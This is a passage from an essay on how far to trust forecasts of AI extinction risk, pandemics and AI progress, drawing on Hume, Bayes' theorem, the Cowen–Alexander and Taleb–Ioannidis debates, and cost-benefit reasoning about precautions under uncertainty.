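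The survey's two dates also conflict. If machines could do every task better than people in 2047, it is hard to see why full automation should take another 69 years. Slow adoption could explain some of the delay. The wording may also explain some of it, since Sarma and colleagues report that reframing the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. The tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. *AI 2027* overestimated AI progress in 2025, by its authors' own grading. Moving every date earlier or later therefore can't correct all these forecasts. A reader has to consider who made each forecast and what it was about. Cost trends for established products remain the best-documented exception, because researchers have compared past forecasts with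 results for dozens of technologies.

### From near-term skill to distant questions

The tournament's organisers have so far been unable to use short-range questions to identify whom to trust about the distant future, as they had hoped to do. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of risks by 2100.

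There were so few questions, many of them about quantities that change slowly, that the scores may not have separated skilled forecasters from lucky ones, so the result isn't evidence that skill fails to transfer. Even if we could measure short-range skill perfectly, we would learn only what skilled forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right.

The AI experts predicted progress better on the AI questions and were also more worried about extinction. Those questions don't directly test their extinction forecasts, because predicting a mathematics score requires different knowledge from predicting whether people will lose control of a machine. Hadshar gives the median answers to the tournament's closing survey, which make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement came from expectations about progress.

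| Extinction risk from AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2% | 0.225% |
| If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

If superforecasters were wrong only about the speed of progress, and became certain that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their own answers would imply a 1% risk of extinction. That is more than four times their original estimate, but half of what the experts estimated without assuming early arrival. Under the same assumption, the experts' estimate would be 6%. The comparison is rough, because these are medians of different answers and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. Still, it suggests that most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and the test scores provide very little evidence about that.

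More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, that will be strong evidence that the superforecasters misjudged the pace of AI, but it will barely test their view of its dangers.

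## When doubt is reasonable, and how far it may go

Track records don't yet show whose view of advanced AI to trust, but readers still have to decide how far to believe each forecast. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume worked on a similar problem about reports of miracles.

### Hume on witnesses

Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) starts from the rule that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. If a hundred observations support one result and fifty support another, we should expect the more common result only with hesitation. If only one in a hundred contradicts it, we can be fairly confident.

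The same rule applies to what other people tell us. We trust witnesses because experience shows they usually tell the truth, so we should trust them less in circumstances where they have often been wrong. Hume was suspicious of witnesses who contradict each other, stand to gain from what they say, or insist on it too forcefully. He also thought people enjoy surprise and wonder so much that they accept amazing stories too easily.

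Forecasters of AI catastrophe fit parts of this description. They disagree widely about the risk, some have a stake in the subject, and their predictions make gripping stories.

The more unusual the reported event, the better the testimony has to be. Hume defined miracles as violations of the laws of nature, and argued that nobody should believe a report of one unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. That extreme standard doesn't apply to extinction through AI, which would break no law of nature.

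A closer parallel is Hume's example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, because nothing in his experience suggested that liquid water would suddenly turn hard. But in a note he added that people in Sumatra could not "reasonably be positive" about what would happen to water in a Moscow winter, because they had never seen it there.

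The prince could therefore refuse to believe in ice until he had strong testimony, but he had no grounds to be sure that water never freezes. Everyone is in his position with AI far more capable than people, because nobody has observed any. Hume's argument supports suspending judgement about what such a system would do. By the same argument, anyone confident that the system would be harmless also needs strong evidence.

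Hume also thought that evidence could establish a catastrophe. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days in 1600, he argued, philosophers should accept it and look for the cause. He thought many analogies made the eventual destruction of nature probable, so extensive and uniform testimony could establish events that seemed to lead to it. Testimony about AI is extensive but far from uniform.

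### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a short version of this argument in 1979: "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so people use the slogan against anything new. Deming would reserve the word for claims that contradict a huge number of exactly comparable observations. The claim that a dropped stone will hang in the air is extraordinary in this sense, but the claim that people could build a flying machine never was, because the stones we have seen fall had no engines or wings. By the same definition, a forecast of superintelligent AI is new but not extraordinary.

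Deming is right that newness is not evidence against a claim. But he credits his definition of "extraordinary" to Hume, and Hume's note on the Indian prince doesn't fit it. Hume said that freezing did not contradict the experience of people in warm climates, yet he still called it "extraordinary" for them and asked for "pretty strong testimony". Deming's rule is also too generous to inventors. He says that failed cold fusion trials stop counting against a new trial if even one circumstance has changed. By that rule, centuries of failed perpetual-motion machines would not count against a new one with a single altered gear.

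We can state the slogan more clearly with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, as *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* does. In terms of odds, the theorem is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

To reach even odds, a claim with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A claim that starts at 5% needs evidence only 19 times as likely. In the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", an extraordinary claim is therefore one with a low starting probability, and a sceptic who uses the slogan has to explain why it is low.

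A low starting probability isn't enough to justify disbelief, either. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican (2025) credits Hume with an early version of the warning against ignoring base rates. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million and a test for it is right 999 times in 1,000. If a million people take the test, about 1,000 healthy people and one sick person will test positive, so a positive result is almost certainly wrong. Hume's maxim gives the right answer here, but Millican shows that this depends on the test having only two possible results.

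The maxim fails for a lottery with a million equally likely tickets. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time. Any particular number had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning, far lower than the newspaper's 1% chance of error, so under the maxim, readers should reject every result it prints. Yet each printed result is still 99% likely to be correct, because a mistaken report would almost always have named some other number.

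How far to trust a surprising forecast depends mainly on how likely its author would have been to make it if it were false. If the new coronavirus had been unable to spread between people, the seven teams that estimated its reproduction number in January 2020 would probably not all have found values above 1. A commentator's prediction of disaster from AI is no evidence if they would have made it whatever the systems could do, and the same goes for a dismissal of the danger.

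### Cowen and Alexander

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen applied a similar scepticism to AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Cowen, 2023). He recommended "radical agnosticism" about the future of AI, called extinction a distant possibility like every other future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused him of the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine.

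Cowen's argument has several premises, and the charge fits some of them better than others. He begins by noting that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era foresaw what these would lead to, and he thinks people can predict the effects of such radical changes only in the short term. The poor record of long-range forecasts supports him, and Alexander doesn't dispute it.

But Cowen also uses fire and printing to reassure his readers, since people were right to go ahead with both. This conflicts with his agnosticism, because the benefits of earlier inventions are reassuring only if those inventions are a good guide to AI, and in that case we do know something about how AI will turn out.

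His next premise is that all specific scenarios are unlikely. This is true of detailed stories such as *AI 2027*, but extinction is an outcome that many different stories could share. If there were 100 equally likely futures and humanity died out in 20 of them, the probability of extinction would be 20%, even though each future had a probability of only 1%.

Alexander illustrates this with a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Anyone could list dozens of things the aliens might want, such as uranium, converts or a home on Venus, and killing everyone would be only one item on the list. But nobody would conclude that the risk was about 1%, because the items are not equally likely and a longer list would not make anyone safer.

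Alexander considers two other ways to argue from uncertainty to a low risk. Cowen might be relying on a low base rate for things that kill humanity, but then he has to explain why the right reference class is major inventions rather than, say, cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one. Or he might assume that an unproven danger has zero probability. Alexander recalls doctors who found no study of whether the new coronavirus spread between people, announced that there was no evidence that it did, and treated this as a reason not to worry. Hume's Sumatrans would have made the same mistake if they had treated their lack of evidence for ice in Moscow as a reason to think there was none.

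Cowen also thinks people who argue about the future for a long time talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a society will hold together. This is plausible, but he offers no data, and four months of argument in the 2022 tournament hardly changed either side's views. If he is right, readers should lower the risk estimates made by people who have spent years on such arguments, though nobody knows by how much.

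The rest of Cowen's case doesn't depend on ignorance being safe, and Alexander barely deals with it. Cowen argues that a long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" is not an option and people should at least get the benefits of AI in return for the upheaval. He also supports work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. The charge of fallacy is therefore fair to his claim that extinction is a distant possibility, but not to his whole argument for going ahead. That argument has a different weakness, which is that it requires judgements about the benefits of AI, about China and about international cooperation over the same period that he says nobody can predict.

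Alexander is wrong that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. AI will either kill everyone, leave people alive but permanently under its control, or do neither. Someone who was totally uncertain about each outcome would have to give all three 50%, which adds up to 150%. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, as Alexander's own objection to counting scenarios implies. His estimate of 33% for extinction needs its own argument, and he says only that he has thought about the question a lot.

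But Alexander is right that a low estimate needs an argument too, and "distant possibility" is a low estimate, even without a number. Cowen has elsewhere expressed his doubt in ways that are easier to defend, because they are consistent with suspending judgement. According to the interview summary in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that those worried about AI need to make a more convincing case. *Tyler Cowen*, a post on Stanford's Book Haven blog, quotes him as never having "been convinced" that AI will destroy the world.

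### Doubting only unwelcome forecasts

People often ask for much better evidence when they dislike a forecast. They can check for this by imagining the same forecasters using the same method to predict something pleasant. If a survey of AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would end all disease by 2100, someone who doubts the same survey's forecast of extinction should find that number just as unreliable.

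Cowen doesn't clearly pass this test. In the post that recommends agnosticism, he expects AI's good effects to considerably outweigh the bad. Two years later, *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* (Cowen and Balwit, 2025) says in its introductory lines, which an editor may have written, that AI can bring an unprecedented age of flourishing and "will also foment a crisis" about what it means to be a person. Cowen could reply that he predicts only broad effects and is agnostic about the details, but extinction is also a broad effect.

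People who worry about AI can be equally selective. Someone might accept METR's trend as proof that AI will soon be dangerous, yet want randomised trials before believing that it will help doctors. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn that hoping for a particular answer can bias the people who build risk models, whether they are advocates who want to show that something is safe or protesters who want to show that it is dangerous.

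Doubting every dramatic forecast equally would avoid the inconsistency, but it would make the doubt uninformative. *Rock is Strong*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses Alexander's example of a security guard who decides that every noise he hears is the wind, in a building that hardly ever gets robbed. If he hears one noise a night and robbers come once in 15 years, he is right more than 99.9% of the time, but the building would be just as safe without him. Someone who dismisses every warning of disaster will also be right nearly every time, but would have been wrong about Covid. To show that their doubt depends on evidence, sceptics must be able to say what would reduce it.

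### When the model may be wrong

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 80%, and a reader doesn't fully trust the model. Ord and colleagues explain how to take this into account. A calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the calculation's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

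Finally, a doubter needs to estimate P(X | not A), the probability of the event if the argument is flawed, which we can call the *fallback estimate*. If the argument gives the event an 80% probability, and the reader thinks the argument has a 30% chance of being sound and has a fallback estimate of 5%, then the reader's overall probability for the event is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 27.5%. The table gives the results for other values.

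| Fallback estimate | Model trusted at 10% | Model trusted at 30% | Model trusted at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 24% | 48% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 24.7% | 48.4% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% | 38% | 56% |
| 50% | 53% | 59% | 68% |

If a model gives an event an 80% chance, a reader who thinks the model is 30% likely to be right can't consistently put the chance below 24%, even if she thinks the event is impossible when the model is wrong. To go below 5%, she would have to think the model is less than 6.25% likely to be right. Another reader who also gives the model a 30% chance of being right, but gives the event a 50% chance if the model is wrong, should put the overall chance at 59%. Two people can therefore distrust the model equally and still disagree about whether the event will probably happen.

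Anyone who doubts a forecast needs a fallback estimate and has to defend it. The fallback might come from a base rate, a simpler trend or another forecaster. It need not be less dramatic than the forecast, because a model can be wrong in either direction. For example, the largest known error in Ajeya Cotra's model made advanced AI seem too far away.

Ord and colleagues developed the formula for very small risks, where it has the opposite effect. If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, there may still be a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the risk given a flawed argument is also one in 1,000, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

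Doubt about a forecast moves the probability towards a fallback estimate, whether that is higher or lower, so doubting a reassuring forecast about AI can raise the estimated risk. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind this forecast is flawed, and the fallback is the AI experts' median of 0.02%, the risk rises to about three in a million.

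It is hard to say how far to trust a model, but Ord and colleagues make it easier by separating three places where an argument can fail:

- **The theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which produces extra heat.
- **The model.** In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
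- **The calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

A reader's confidence in the whole argument should be roughly the product of their confidence in each part. For a model like the one behind *AI 2027*, a reader might give 60% to the theory that longer task time horizons lead to a superhuman coder, 55% to the assumed growth curve if the theory holds, and 90% to the code being correct, which gives about 30% overall. These numbers are judgements too, but other people can dispute each one separately.

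The same multiplication gives some support to Cowen's joke about nine-part arguments for AI catastrophe that rest on eight new concepts. If each of nine necessary steps has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the argument has only a 39% chance of being sound. But the conclusion could be true even if the argument is unsound, so the fallback estimate still matters.

Past failures can sometimes help us decide how much to trust a forecast. Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers as a lower limit on the rate of serious errors. One analysis put the retraction rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 under close scrutiny. In the American evaluation of Covid death forecasts, a third of the models did no better than the baseline. Nobody has a comparable count for models of transformative AI.

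Trust should rise when independent arguments agree. If two independent models both give 80% and the reader trusts each at 30%, the chance that at least one is sound is 51%. If the reader falls back to 5% when neither is sound, their estimate rises from 27.5% with one model to about 43% with two. But models often share flaws. The seven early estimates of Covid's spread shared data and an assumption, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate studies.

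### Giving a range

A reader who cannot defend a single fallback estimate or a single level of trust in the model can use a range for each and calculate the range of results. If the model gives an event an 80% probability, her trust in the model is between 10% and 50%, and her fallback estimate is between 0% and 20%, then her probability for the event lies between 8% and 50%. She suspends judgement about much of the question but still rules out the view that the event is nearly impossible or nearly certain.

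Ranges are especially useful for extinction risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that estimates of such risks may remain uncertain by orders of magnitude even after a lot of research. The uncertainty can also be lopsided. A risk estimated at 5% could really be a hundred times lower, but not a hundred times higher, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

One objection is that a person who gives too wide a range of probabilities can never learn anything. A range of 0% to 100% stays the same whatever the evidence, because Bayes' theorem never changes a probability of 0% or 100%. Even a narrower range can widen at first. Suppose a sceptic starts with 0.1% to 20% and sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her new range is about 1% to 71%, which is much wider in percentage points.

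The objection succeeds against total agnosticism but not against ranges in general. After two more pieces of independent evidence of the same strength, the sceptic's range runs from 50% to 99.6%, so she has learned that the claim is at least as likely as not. To learn in this way, she has to rule out some probabilities at the start and say why.

### Six questions to ask about a forecast

To use the formula, a reader needs to know what she would believe without the forecast, how far to trust the method behind it, and whether it describes a definite event. Six questions help her find this out.

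1. *How many similar cases are there?* They supply a base rate, which can serve as the fallback estimate.
2. *How well has anyone measured the mechanism?* A measured mechanism gives a reason to expect the future to resemble the past, and may show when it won't.
3. *How far does the forecast go beyond the horizon at which people have tested the method?* The errors in epidemic forecasts grew quickly from week to week.
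4. *What has the same method already got right?* Success at a different task counts for much less.
5. *How independent is the source?* This covers both Hume's worry about interested witnesses and the problem of forecasters who share data or assumptions.
6. *How clear is the outcome?* If nobody can tell whether the event has happened, a probability for it means little.

Adding the answers into a score would be a mistake, because strength on one question can't always make up for weakness on another. For example, twenty independent teams with excellent records couldn't give a useful probability for an event that nobody had defined. The table applies the questions to five claims.

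| | Hospital admissions next month | Pandemic warning, late February 2020 | AI task time horizon in a year | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Extinction through AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Years of weekly counts | Several new respiratory viruses | About seven years of AI models | None for the whole job | None |
| Mechanism | Well measured | Well measured for spread, poorly for deaths | A trend with no tested equation | Partly known from shorter tasks | No tested theory |
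| Beyond tested horizon | No | By months | Slightly | By more than a year | By decades |
| Record of the method | Good for deaths, poor for cases | Good for other diseases, but far too high in 2009 | Good for up to about a year | OpenAI's own results on short tasks | None that is relevant |
| Independence | Many separate teams | Several teams with shared data | Outside testers who need companies' cooperation | The company judges itself | Forecasters partly selected by their views |
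| Outcome | A reported count | Clear for spread | Clear, but hard to measure | Depends on the definition | Clear |

Mild doubt is reasonable about forecasts of next month's hospital admissions, and it should mostly concern the prediction interval. Readers can plan around the CDC's central figure, but when admissions are rising or falling fast, they should expect the outcome to fall outside the 95% interval more often than one time in 20, as happened with forecasts of cases. They have no reason to ignore the forecast or believe it false. Scoring the admissions forecasts over several complete waves would show how much wider the intervals should be.

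The pandemic warning of late February 2020 combined claims that deserved different amounts of doubt. By then it was unreasonable to believe that the virus couldn't spread widely, since every early estimate of its reproduction number was above 1. Someone who expected it to die out needed to explain what would stop it. Sustained spread outside China should have removed most of the remaining doubt about a pandemic. But it was reasonable to suspend judgement about the number of deaths, within a range of at least a factor of ten, because nobody yet knew how deadly infection was or how people would react. Data from cruise ships, and later from blood surveys, could narrow that range.

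It would be reasonable to expect the AI task time horizon to grow over the next year but to doubt any exact figure. METR's latest estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. With the doubling time of 3.6 months, the best system a year later would manage about ten weeks of work at a 50% success rate. METR's slowest and fastest doubling times, 196 and 89 days, give 3.5 and 17 weeks. A fair range would be wider still, because METR has few tasks long enough to test such systems. Forecasts of no growth have been wrong every year so far. More long tasks with measured human times would reduce doubt about the figure, but not about what it means for ordinary jobs.

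OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. A company can set a target it thinks it has only a modest chance of meeting, so the date should not be read as a forecast. OpenAI also has a stake in the announcement and can influence both the result and what counts as success. The date is therefore weak evidence of when an automated researcher will arrive, but that is not a reason to believe OpenAI will miss it.

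OpenAI's own research tasks gave a rough estimate of a 50% task time horizon of a little over two hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. If that continued, the horizon would reach about 22 hours, or three working days, by March 2028. If it doubled twice as fast, it would reach nearly six weeks by then. A system that completes three-day tasks half the time would hardly amount to a researcher, but one that completes six-week tasks at that rate might, so it is reasonable to suspend judgement while leaning somewhat towards a later date. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by publishing in advance a definition of what counts as a researcher and letting outsiders test whether a system can choose a research question, carry out the project and produce results that other researchers use.

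The strongest doubt is reasonable for forecasts of human extinction through AI by 2100. There are no similar cases, no tested theory and no relevant track record, so a reader can reasonably refuse to accept any single number, including the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. A range that reflects this doubt should include both figures and probably extend well beyond them in each direction. But the reader can't reasonably call the risk negligible, because that low estimate would be equally unsupported.

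Several kinds of evidence could reduce this doubt. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate also predicts the frequency of smaller, more common disasters. For AI, that would mean a theory that predicts how often systems of different abilities escape human control, and how badly, before the incidents happen. If its predictions stayed accurate as systems became more capable, its estimate of extinction risk would deserve much more trust, whether high or low. Independent teams would also have to reach similar estimates by different routes, and critics would have to look for flaws those estimates share.

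## Acting on forecasts that cannot be well tested

Someone who refuses to accept any single probability of extinction from AI may still have to vote on an AI law or divide up a safety budget. People often prepare for events they don't expect to happen. A homeowner who is almost certain her house will never burn down still buys fire insurance, because the premium is small compared with the value of the house. Evidence too weak to justify believing a forecast can still justify an action that takes little money or effort, but even a fairly well-supported forecast may not justify one that takes a great deal of either.

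### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the disaster has probability p, the precaution saves p × L on average. It is worth taking if this is more than C, that is, if

p > C/L

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a government knows only that its probability is between 0.1% and 10%. The table shows three hypothetical precautions, each of which would prevent the whole loss.

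| Precaution | Cost | C/L | Average net gain if p is 0.1% | Average net gain if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning system | $50 million | 0.05% | $50 million | $9.95 billion |
| Stockpile | $2 billion | 2% | −$1.9 billion | $8 billion |
| Closing an industry | $20 billion | 20% | −$19.9 billion | −$10 billion |

At any probability in the range, the early-warning system is worth buying and closing the industry is a mistake, so people whose estimates differ a hundredfold can agree about both. Their disagreement matters only for the stockpile, which is worth buying if the probability is above 2%.

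Precautions rarely prevent the whole loss. If the stockpile prevented only a quarter of it, the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 8%. So a government needs to know how much of the loss a precaution would prevent, as well as how likely the disaster is. The rule also treats one loss of $100 billion as no worse than a hundred losses of $1 billion. Someone who could not recover from the large loss should be willing to pay more to avoid it, which is why people buy insurance even though insurers make a profit.

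The government could decide whether to buy the stockpile by choosing the option with the smaller worst-case regret. Buying wastes $1.9 billion if the probability is 0.1%, while not buying forgoes $8 billion if it is 10%, so by this rule the government should buy. The rule is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range, 5.05%, which depends almost entirely on the upper end. The upper end therefore needs its own evidence, because otherwise an advocate could nearly double the midpoint just by saying that the probability might be 20%.

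The government could also pay for a study of the probability before deciding. If it considers 0.1% and 10% equally likely, buying the stockpile immediately gains $3.05 billion on average. If a study first revealed the true probability, the government would buy only if it was 10% and would gain $4 billion on average, so the study is worth up to $950 million. But if a stockpile bought after the study would prevent only half the loss, the average gain from waiting falls to $1.5 billion, and the government should buy immediately. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the late stockpile would prevent more than 81% of the loss.

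### Taleb and Ioannidis

In June 2020, Nassim Taleb and John Ioannidis debated a real decision of this kind. The organisers asked both whether forecasting had failed for Covid and published their answers simultaneously (*Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis*, 2020). Both thought it had. Taleb concluded that governments should concentrate on stopping the virus without trying to predict its course, while Ioannidis concluded that they needed more reliable information for decisions that would cost billions.

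Taleb's argument depends on how deadly the worst pandemics are. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, cite an analysis of 72 past pandemics whose death tolls have a *fat tail*. This means that the chance of a pandemic killing more than x people falls only slowly as x grows, roughly in proportion to x^(−α). If α is 1, a toll ten times as high is a tenth as likely. Pandemics that kill tens of millions then add as much to the average toll as pandemics that kill millions. The analysis put α below 1, so the largest pandemics add the most. The average of past tolls is then a poor guide, because it could change completely with the next extreme case. (The size of the world's population does put a limit on the average.)

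Uncertainty about the growth rate also raises the expected number of infections. Suppose ten people have a virus. If infections grow at a continuous rate of 0.20 a day, about 4,000 people will have it after 30 days. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.25, the average rate is the same, but the expected number is about 9,500 because the faster rate adds many more infections than the slower rate removes.

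Taleb and colleagues therefore reject the idea that governments should delay a decision because they will know more later. In their analogy, passengers who doubt the pilot's skill should leave the plane while they still can. Taleb and colleagues limit this advice to dangers that multiply and threaten a whole system. Taleb thinks it is misleading to compare an individual's risk from Covid with the risk of driving, because infections multiply and car crashes don't. On 26 January 2020, when little was known about the virus, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) recommended restricting travel.

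In his March opinion article *A fiasco in the making?*, Ioannidis (2020) emphasised how little governments knew. He thought the share of infected Americans who would die could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1%. At the low end, he argued, locking down the world would do far more harm than the virus. He wanted countries to test random samples of their populations repeatedly to find out how many people had the virus and how fast it was spreading.

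Taleb accused Ioannidis of telling governments to wait. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that his article said the opposite, and that an immediate lockdown certainly makes sense when 50 million deaths are possible. The article is less clear than that. It says that short lockdowns "may be bearable" if the pandemic fades, but it never recommends one. Ioannidis also says in it that he does not endorse the scenario of more than 40 million deaths worldwide.

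Ioannidis and colleagues' better objection to Taleb is that some precautions are too burdensome. Seat belts are cheap, they argue, but a prolonged lockdown is more like forbidding everyone to commute, or paying more for fire insurance than the house is worth. Precautions can also have disastrous outcomes. They cite an estimate that prolonged lockdowns might cause 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis between 2020 and 2025. Governments planning for the worst effects of the virus should therefore consider those of a lockdown too.

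By that summer, both sides supported masks and avoiding large gatherings. Taleb and colleagues saw lockdowns as a painful, temporary measure that governments needed because they had failed to control their borders and quarantine travellers early. The two sides still disagreed, mostly about how much evidence to require before acting and when to stop.

### What each got right

Taleb was right that delay was harmful. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the response was often "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The Inquiry found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the British government had introduced restrictions before 16 March 2020. Its estimate that an earlier lockdown would have saved 23,000 lives is disputed, but the argument for speed doesn't depend on it. At the growth rates of 0.15 and 0.25 a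 day used above, infections grow about 90-fold and 1,800-fold in 30 days, so a government that waited a month for better data would have faced a much larger epidemic.

Taleb's argument is much weaker as a guide to how long precautions should last. Norman and colleagues reject traditional cost-benefit analysis for such risks and warn that failing to reduce mobility "will eventually cost everything". If the possible loss is everything, no restriction is too severe, and the argument gives a government no way to decide when to lift one.

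Ioannidis was right that the data were poor, as a critic at Science-Based Medicine later conceded. He was also right to worry about the harm lockdowns could do. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four UK governments had examined the wider effects closely enough, including those on children's education and health, or had a plan for ending the first lockdown. But it rejected the criticism that the governments were wrong to impose that lockdown.

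Ioannidis badly underestimated the virus. In March he illustrated his argument by assuming that 1% of Americans would catch it, which gave about 10,000 deaths. He later insisted that this was not a prediction, but it was still a strange assumption for a new virus with a reproduction number well above 1. His April forecast of fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season also proved far too low. More than a million Americans eventually died of Covid, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*.

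In March 2020, a government could have acted on both arguments by imposing restrictions immediately, collecting better data while they were in place, and deciding in advance what results would justify lifting them.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

The C/L rule doesn't distinguish between precautions that people choose and those that a government imposes on them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor think this difference is crucial. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Policymakers who act on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to the public, which they can't do unless the forecaster has explained it to them.

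Explaining a policy matters most when its burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open releases of AI models. Companies and users who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a speculative risk, and they could fairly ask for an explanation.

Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, who must justify their probabilities and answer the concern that these are too high. Opponents of restrictions don't have to show that the probabilities aren't too low. Narayanan and Kapoor would demand the same scrutiny of low estimates if someone used those to argue for restrictions.

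Taleb reverses the burden of proof when the survival of a whole system is at stake. He wants evidence that something is harmless before people accept the risk. Most countries use both rules. Police need grounds to search a house, while a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Both rules determine who loses out when nobody knows the risk, but neither is evidence of how large the risk is. An AI company that releases a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they too can ask for a justification.

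Citizens can accept a restriction without agreeing on a probability. Ioannidis and Taleb disagreed about almost everything in Covid forecasting, but both accepted a short lockdown early in a pandemic. A government could have justified one to both of them by explaining what might happen and how soon it would review the decision.

Molly Hickman, a forecaster who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that probabilities can help policymakers even when nobody can establish them firmly. Governments must divide money between dangers such as asteroids, climate change and AI, and she thinks many speculative arguments about a larger risk can be more useful for this than a solid estimate of a tiny one. She cares less about the exact probability of extinction than about which events would be warning signs and how much risk a government is prepared to accept. She also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor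 rely on estimates themselves, because they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and so need some idea of the range.

Hickman is right that a government can't avoid making some judgement about the risk, but it still has to justify that judgement, because a range whose upper end is a guess can make almost any precaution look worthwhile.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader who commented on their essay argued that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also be helpful if it is high. In the example above, Narayanan and Kapoor's test uses only the 0.1% column. The early-warning system passes but the stockpile fails, although the stockpile would gain $8 billion on average if the probability were 10%. Their burden of proof could justify rejecting a ban on open models, because a ban limits people's freedom.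 It is a weaker reason to reject a stockpile or a research programme, which costs taxpayers money but doesn't restrict what anyone can do.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

As the possible loss (L) grows, the ratio of a precaution's cost to that loss (C/L) shrinks. Some people consider extinction infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. For them C/L is zero, and any precaution that might help is worthwhile, however small the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice.

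The wager doesn't help to choose a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. If there is even a tiny chance that they are right, the expected loss is infinite whether or not AI is restricted. Large finite losses cause a similar problem. For a disaster that would kill eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is eight if the probability is one in a billion, and 8,000 if it is one in a million. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart for an event with no precedent, so a guess would determine how much to spend. Ioannidis and colleagues raise this problem by asking whether Taleb would prepare for an event with a probability of 0.1%, 0.001% or one in a hundred trillion.

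A precaution against an unlikely disaster is a Pascal's wager only when the probability is so small, and so poorly supported, that the size of the loss alone makes the precaution look worthwhile. Insuring a house against fire doesn't fit that description, because although a fire in any given year is very unlikely, insurance companies have records of fires and the loss is finite. Searching for dangerous asteroids doesn't fit it either, since astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen from how often smaller ones do.

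The published median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 are 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. In a population of eight billion, these amount to about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts either number can justify a large safety budget without giving any value to future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe that killed billions would have drastic implications for policy, but their main objection is that nobody has good evidence for the 1%. Calling the policy a Pascal's wager adds little to that objection.

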